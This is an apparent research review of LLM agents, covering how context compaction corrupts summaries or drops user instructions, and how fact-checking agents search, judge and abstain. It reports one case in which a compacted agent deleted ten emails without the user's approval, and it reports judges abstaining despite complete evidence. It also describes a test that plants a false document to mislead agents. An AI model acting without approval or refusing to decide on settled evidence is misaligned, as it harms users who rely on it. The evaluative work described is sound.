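Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarising prompts from agent systems and found that 21 instruct the summariser to include past decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. The summariser therefore writes its own view of the task alongside the facts, and the agent may treat both as established.

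Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries from OpenClaw's summaries of AppWorld runs. They counted an entry as supported if its content came from a tool's output or the previous summary, but didn't count the user's instructions as a source. They found no support for 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open to-do items and 86.1% of pending requests from the user. The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because an entry that correctly restated the task could still count as unsupported.

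Min and Chen had language models trace 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, after excluding nine failures on tasks with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the 35, that action carried out an entry in the agent's summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs, three contradicted the outputs, and four were supported.

In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do item to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The original instruction was still in the agent's context, but the agent followed the simpler one in the summary.

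These counts don't show how often an unsupported entry causes a failure. Agents also act on such entries in successful runs. Min and Chen found that unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). The 35 failures came from only ten task templates, with nine from a single template.

Their remedy is to delete unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary:

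1. The harness splits the summary into entries and retrieves passages from the tool outputs that might support them.
2. A separate model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those passages or from the previous summary.
3. The harness deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

The summariser writes new unsupported decisions and to-do items at every compaction. Each summary had about four, but only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary.

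The method improved consistency in all four tests. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Test set and model | Full history | Summaries | Summaries after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
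| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The smallest gain, 2.1 points, amounts to two tasks, and average success in that test fell by one point. Consistency also depended on the judge, falling below that of ordinary summaries in three of the four tests when the summarising model judged its own entries.

Deleting an entry can also do harm. In one AppWorld task, the harness removed a correct note about who should receive a text message. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the user's instructions, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

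Having a source is an even weaker guarantee for a search agent than it is in AppWorld, because AppWorld's apps return true facts about a simulated world, while a web page may be wrong. The method would keep a false claim copied from a web page and might delete a correct doubt about it.

### Lost instructions

In AppWorld, the harness keeps the user's instructions outside the summary. If a summary replaces everything, the instructions survive only if the summariser repeats them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeys at first. The summary then describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. In one of the paper's test sets, at most 28.6% of such conditions survived compaction.

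Salle and colleagues found a lower overall loss in 44 real coding sessions. They used a language model to extract 269 instructions from the users' messages and to check whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries lost 19% in total, but the rate depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 35.9% |
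| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

A second judging model put the total loss at 24.5% and found the same broad pattern.

Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through repeated compactions, all of the kinds most likely to be lost. The task, from the ProgramBench benchmark, was to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet, or basing the code on the original. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the rules.

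It is less clear that losing a rule makes an agent break it. In the ProgramBench runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, the rates were 29% and 19% among instructions that became relevant again. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke rules before its first compaction, so compaction can't explain those violations.

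Even so, a harness can easily avoid this risk by copying the user's instructions word for word into the context after each compaction. These instructions are usually short, and in fact-checking they may include conditions such as using only sources from before a certain date.

### Why some benchmarks show little damage

Salle and colleagues also found that compaction often had little effect on scores. They used three benchmarks in which agents work for hours: ProgramBench, PaperBench (reproducing research papers) and PostTrainBench (improving small language models). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored similarly whether the harness compacted the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lower threshold and two at the higher one.

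GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception. On PaperBench, it scored about 0.60 when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 at 160,000.

None of four variations on ordinary summarising did reliably better, including one that saved the entire history to a file the agent could consult. Methods that discarded more information sometimes hurt performance. When the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. The experiments covered only three papers, two programs and six model-training tasks, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed moderate effects.

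These results fit with CompAct-Bench's once you consider where each agent's progress is stored. In all three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent works on files that survive compaction. CompAct-Bench's software issues are similar, and the agent also did well on them after a late compaction. The large losses were in search, where the agent had no files to return to.

The two studies also differ in summary length. A 10% limit left about 2,900 tokens for a late search history and only about 230 for an early coding one, while Salle and colleagues let the model set the length of its summaries. Their agents also had hours to recover lost information, while a search agent in CompAct-Bench sometimes had only three actions. With so many differences between the studies, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Chen and colleagues ran continuations only at the 10% limit,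 so it is also unclear how much a longer summary would have helped.

Most search agents are closer to the search side of this comparison. They can reopen a web page but can't recover their reasons for rejecting it. A harness could give them something like a coding agent's files by saving candidates, rejections and exact quotations outside the context window. Saved history didn't help the agents in Salle and colleagues' experiments, but those agents already had their own files, so a search agent might benefit more.

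## Where fact-checking agents go wrong

A fact-checking agent may have to stop without finding anything, whereas a question-answering agent can stop when it finds the answer. This is because a fact-checking agent can return "not enough information" as well as "supported" or "refuted". That verdict is correct only if no available evidence settles the claim, and the user can't tell from it whether the agent missed or misread evidence that does.

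A fact-checking agent has to end its search at some point, even if it has found nothing useful, and then decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. Better searching doesn't help if the agent requires too much evidence or too little.

Accuracy figures for fact-checking also need more careful interpretation. A guessed date is nearly always wrong, but a random guess among three verdicts is right about a third of the time. If most claims in a test set are false, an agent that always answers "refuted" can score well without checking any of them.

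### Searching only when unsure

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, had one model make both decisions in a single step. With c for the claim, E for the evidence so far and k for the model's own knowledge, the rule is

f(c, E, k) = a verdict if the model is confident, and a search query otherwise.

E starts empty, so the model can judge a claim without searching. If it uses up its searches, the harness makes it give a verdict.

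The model often repeated queries, even when instructed to look for something new. The harness therefore ended the search after two very similar queries or results in a row. On 631 claims, this cut search costs by about a third with no loss of accuracy.

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE spent 7.6 times less on model calls and 16.5 times less on searches than earlier systems did on average, at similar accuracy. Much of the saving came from claims that the model judged from memory. Forcing at least one search per claim nearly doubled search costs without improving the verdicts.

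How well a model can check claims from memory depends on what it already knows. Without searching, GPT-4o did about as well as it did with search on one test set, but on another its F1 for false claims fell from 0.68 to 0.57. A verdict from memory also gives the reader nothing to check. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) at least labels each verdict with its kind of source, including a label for verdicts based only on the model's own knowledge.

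FIRE returns only "true" or "false", and Xie and colleagues removed claims labelled "not supported" from two of their test sets. Their results therefore don't show whether the agent can tell when to abstain. When they examined 135 wrong verdicts by hand, they attributed 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence and eight to excessive strictness. In one of those eight, the model rejected a claim because the puzzle's name was "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" in the claim but "Word-Cross Puzzle" in the evidence. They attributed another 44 to ambiguous claims and wrong labels in the test data.

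### Memory within a claim and across claims

*AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks entries in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as (Mack Rides, country, Germany). The agent has at most eight rounds to check a fact. In each round, it receives the fact, its latest query with the full results, and a running summary of everything earlier. A separate model updates the summary.

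The agent first learns from a larger model's successful runs. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one, and subtracts 0.05 for every search after the first. On relations that were rare in training, these were the results:

| Version | Average F1 for true and false facts | Searches per fact |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 0.777 | 1.00 |
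| Agent before training | 0.832 | 1.82 |
| After learning from the larger model | 0.864 | 3.24 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.871 | 1.63 |

Reinforcement learning halved the number of searches, but this mostly reversed an increase from the previous stage. A typical run had so few searches that there was little history to summarize.

The agent is designed to always reach a verdict, even when the evidence is insufficient. Under this reward, another search increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than five percentage points, which is a risky incentive for a system meant to catch errors. On a Korean company's knowledge graph, where the penalty was 0.12, reinforcement learning raised F1 for true facts from 0.745 to 0.794 but lowered it for false ones from 0.440 to 0.422. The test had only 114 false facts, so the drop may be due to chance.

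*MERMAID* (Cao, He et al., 2026) keeps evidence from one claim to the next. A model first breaks the claim into subjects, relations and objects. The harness looks up the subjects and objects in a shared store and adds the most relevant sentences to the prompt. The agent then reasons and searches for up to five steps before it must give a verdict. The harness saves the new evidence under the names it concerns.

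With GPT-4o, MERMAID scored one to three F1 points higher than FIRE on three test sets. MERMAID also had more search tools, including Wikipedia and Google Scholar, so its store of saved evidence may not explain the difference. Cao and colleagues report that the store reduced the number of searches. But the store could also spread errors, because a false page saved while checking one claim can mislead the agent on every later claim about the same person or company.

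### One claim and five ways to search

Fact-checking agents both search and judge, so you can't tell from their scores which step went wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by keeping the same judge and changing the search. The paper illustrates the methods with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", which requires three passages: one that identifies Mira as the founder of Acme, one that gives her birthplace as Alder, and one that places Alder in France.

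- The single pass searches once, using the claim as the query. It may miss the passage about Alder, which has no important word in common with the claim except "France".
- The adaptive gate shows the model what the search found and asks whether anything is missing. If the passages about Mira are there, the model can ask which country Alder is in. It can search up to three times.
- The question ledger starts by writing up to three questions, such as who founded Acme and where the founder was born. It searches for each, marks which ones it has answered, and makes one follow-up search for each of the others.
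- The dependency controller answers questions in order. It must find a quotation showing that Mira founded Acme before it can ask where Mira was born, and a program checks that the quotation is in the source.
- The tool agent chooses its own actions. It can search, read passages, re-rank them or finish, with at most twelve decisions and six searches.

Every method ends by giving the judge a packet of at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. The judge doesn't see the answers the model worked out during the search, except with the dependency controller, which also passes on its chain of reasoning. Each time new passages arrive, the gate and the ledger choose the packet's passages again by relevance to the original claim, so a new passage about Acme could push out the one about Alder.

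The searches and the judge all used Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The test had 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to fool fact-checking systems.

The agent checked each claim under two evidence conditions. In the easy condition, the collection held little besides the evidence that human annotators had used: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and a separate set of one to ten annotator-written answers for each AVeriTeC claim. In the hard condition, the agent searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER datasets and a large archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

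### When the evidence is easy to find

In the easy condition, the single pass put a complete set of evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More searching could hardly improve on that:

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Adaptive gate | 81.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 4.4–4.6 |
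| Dependency controller | 67.0% | 51.6% | 45.0% | 7.9–9.8 |
| Tool agent | 80.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 4.3–7.2 |

The loops made roughly two to nine times as many model calls as the single pass, without a consistent gain. The gate and the ledger scored lower, but this doesn't show that searching did harm, because in 21 of the combined 22 cases where they changed whether a verdict was right, the judge had received exactly the same text as in the single pass.

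Only the dependency controller was clearly worse. It often failed to produce a plan or an intermediate answer in the required format, and the researchers counted every such run as an error, even though the judge still gave a verdict. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether planning the questions in order helps.

The tool agent had trouble deciding when to stop. On the two Wikipedia sets, 99 of its 193 runs ended because it repeated an earlier action. On AVeriTeC it always declared itself finished, but in 31 of 100 runs its notes still listed an open question.

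### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

The single pass returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the packet contained the complete evidence. The judge itself returned "not enough information" for 15 of those 33. For the other 18, it reached a different verdict and the harness overturned it.

The harness does this with validation rules, which check the judge's reply after it has decided:

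- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6.
- "Supported" also requires the judge to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

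When a verdict breaks a rule, the harness changes it to "not enough information". One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge had a passage showing that the holiday honours those contributions, marked it as refuting the claim and concluded that the claim was false. It then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The harness detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to "not enough information".

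The same thing happened with four other claims. In all five, taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer.

Across all 293 claims, the rules replaced 24 verdicts with abstentions. Ten of those verdicts had been right. In five cases the abstention corrected a wrong verdict, and in the other nine both the verdict and the abstention were wrong.

The rule about reporting words did the most damage, overturning ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One claim, about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, triggered the rule because the harness treated "states" as a verb. Together, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 right.

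These are faults in one set of rules, and a better word list would fix some of them. There may also be good reason for a harness to withhold a verdict that it can't trace to a passage. But an operator who looked only at the final verdicts would blame the judge for abstaining too often, and might add searches to try to fix this.

When the judge itself abstained, it mostly seemed to require more explicit proof than the annotators did. It didn't infer that a film described as science fiction isn't a horror film, or that a story from a satirical website is false. In other cases it failed to take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. Claude proposed these explanations based on the saved replies, and no one validated them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the records.

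### Searching the full collections

With the full collections, the accuracy of the single pass fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. None of the loops recovered the loss:

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Adaptive gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
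| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

On the Wikipedia sets, the single pass's right verdicts on the 65 claims marked as lacking evidence fell from 49 in the easy condition to 14. On the 128 claims marked as supported or refuted, it got 101 right in both conditions, so missing evidence doesn't explain the drop.

For most of those 65 claims, the small collections held nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. With the full Wikipedia, which has pages about the people and places in the claims, the judge answered "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of the 65. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the extra verdicts were justified, so some may be correct and those claims mislabeled.

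The problem was different on AVeriTeC, where the agent had to find and interpret ordinary web pages without the annotators' answers. Only 39 of 99 claims had all their cited pages in the archive, and the single pass delivered all of those pages to the judge for only six of them. But accuracy also halved on the 39 claims with all their pages, from 66.7% to 33.3%, so a more complete archive wouldn't be enough. The agent would also need to find the right passage among an average of about half a million per claim.

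The tool agent searched more when the evidence was harder to find, and 103 of its 293 runs reached the step limit. On the Wikipedia sets, it found complete evidence for 98 claims but passed it to the judge for only 85, while the single pass did so for 109. Some of the agent's errors could therefore have come from choosing the wrong passages after finding the right ones.

### How much identical runs differ

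Small differences between the methods mean little, because rerunning the same method also gave different results. The researchers repeated the single pass on the full collections with randomness turned off. The judge received the same text for 292 of 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy went from 62% to 66% on FEVER, from 57% to 52% on FEVER 2.0 and from 36% to 38% on AVeriTeC.

The cause is uncertain, but one possibility is that the server kept reloading the model and reusing stored results from earlier requests. When the researchers ran all the methods again with the model loaded only once, most of the variation between identical requests disappeared. The gate then gained one to four points over the single pass, correcting seven verdicts and making one correct verdict wrong. The ledger corrected 21 and made 19 wrong, and the tool agent corrected 34 and made 24 wrong. Even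 the gate's gain could be due to chance, and it was far too small to make up the loss.

The 293 claims are also a weak sample, because there are only about 100 from each source and the researchers had used all of them while developing the system. They therefore tested the single pass and the tool agent on 714 other Wikipedia claims. The single pass scored 55.7% with about one model call per claim, and the agent scored 54.2% with 8.8 calls. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's score relative to the single pass runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.1, which rules out a large benefit from this agent on Wikipedia claims. The researchers did not run a second test on AVeriTeC, where the agent had looked most promising.

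This study used one 9-billion-parameter model for all its searching. A stronger model might write better queries, choose better passages and make fewer formatting errors, so the results don't show that search loops are useless in general.

### Larger models as judges

In another part of the study, ten models from eight families judged the same packets. All of them ended with "not enough information" on some claims that had a clear label. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did so least, on 17 of 215 such claims, compared with 37 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, 28 for the 122-billion-parameter one and 82 for the most cautious judge. Most of these abstentions came from the judges, not the validation rules. The researchers didn't check whether the packets contained complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

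A companion study fills part of that gap. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four judges the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims:

| Judge | Right verdicts | Claims decided | Share of decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen, 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
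| Gemma, 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron, 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen, 9B, majority of five votes | 196 | 212 | 77% |

The larger Qwen model was somewhat more reliable when it decided, but it abstained so often that it had fewer correct verdicts overall. Abstaining lowered its total this much because 70% of the claims in this sample were marked as supported or refuted. It would do less harm in a collection where most claims can't be settled.

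The study also tested a more elaborate check, in which two model roles propose quotations for and against the claim. An auditor assesses each quotation without seeing which side proposed it, and a program then derives the verdict. Used alone, this procedure abstained on almost half the claims. Using the 9B judge's verdict whenever the procedure abstained got 195 claims right, one fewer than simple voting with similar compute. As with reviews of a draft answer, an operator should compare such a procedure with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

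When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the systems they tested still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The single pass with the full Wikipedia gave verdicts on unsupported claims far more often. This may be because pages about a claim's own subject are more misleading than pages on a similar topic, or because Wikipedia has enough evidence to settle some claims that the annotators thought it couldn't.

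Leading models also have trouble abstaining outside fact-checking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 of them on pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and abstain in the other. They were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have abstained. The results suggest that greater ability doesn't automatically bring better judgement about when to abstain.

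### Larger models that search for themselves

The best test of a larger model in a fact-checking loop is a small one by Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026). In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same claims with different evidence. ClimateCheck consists of social-media claims about the climate.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
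|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A loop like FIRE's, up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The model did much worse on AVeriTeC with retrieved passages than with no evidence. It may have memorized many of the claims, which come from published fact-checks, and then abstained or changed its answer when the search returned irrelevant text. A second search helped on AVeriTeC but not on ClimateCheck.

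The loop also stopped too early. The model triggered a second search on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 33 claims wrong, so at least 17 of the errors were on claims with only one search. A better search engine or a stricter test for stopping might have prevented many of them.

A false document can have the same effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on questions they answer by combining records, such as certificates and delivery logs that together identify a reliable supplier. It then adds one ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. It still found at least one truthful record on every question.

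Besides stopping too early, the agent sometimes gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it. The researchers found this in two runs they examined closely. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when the researchers put all the records and the false document directly into the prompt. It then answered 91 of 100 questions correctly.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised accuracy only from 12% to 28% in a single run. Telling the agent to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67%, but that instruction was written with this particular trap in mind. The test is also deliberately hard, because only the false document states an answer directly. Adding a truthful document that also states an answer directly raised accuracy to 63%. A check for sufficient context wouldn't catch the problem, because a false statement can count as sufficient.

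### Removing doubtful claims after the search

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole answer, a harness can delete the parts that have weak support. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, do this with conformal filtering, which sets the cut-off from examples with known labels. An agent searches up to three times and writes an answer, and a model splits the answer into separate claims. Each claim c gets the score

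R(c) = max(0, the highest value of s(d) · sim(c, d) over all retrieved passages d),

where s(d) is how closely the passage matched the query that found it, and sim(c, d) is how closely the claim matches the passage.

The harness then sets the cut-off:

1. It takes n questions for which a verifier has labelled every claim in the answer as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer, it records V, the highest score of any unsupported claim. If the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and only the last claim is unsupported, V is 0.5.
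3. It sorts the values of V and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In new answers, it deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

With 30 questions and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 30th V in ascending order, which is the highest. If a new question comes from the same mix, its V is equally likely to take any rank among the 31 values. The chance that it exceeds the cut-off, which would let an unsupported claim through, is therefore at most 1 in 31.

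This guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It covers only what the verifier counts as supported, and here the verifier was the same model that had written the answer. An answer with every claim deleted also counts as fully supported.

The guarantee holds even though the agent chooses its own searches, as long as the agent doesn't change. The same is true of stopping thresholds set on whole runs. An earlier paper by Rehman and Yeh, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), applied the same filter after several dependent searches.

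Adaptive search also changes what the score measures. A passage from a follow-up search keeps its score for matching the follow-up query, which may have drifted from the user's question. In the earlier Philipsburg example, an agent that began searching for the town in Pennsylvania would find pages that closely matched its query, so claims about the wrong town could score highly and pass the filter.

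Rehman and Yeh tested the filter on 60 questions from each of three sets, repeatedly splitting them into 30 for setting the cut-off and 30 for testing. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna:

| Test set | Fully supported without the filter | Answers left at the 90% target | Fully supported among those | Answers left at the 95% target | Fully supported among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
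| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 74.4% | 89.4% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of outputs counted as fully supported at the 95% target, but this included the 83% of outputs that were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 89.1% were fully supported, which is below the target. Llama 3.1 8B also fell short, with 21% of its answers remaining and 91.5% of those fully supported.
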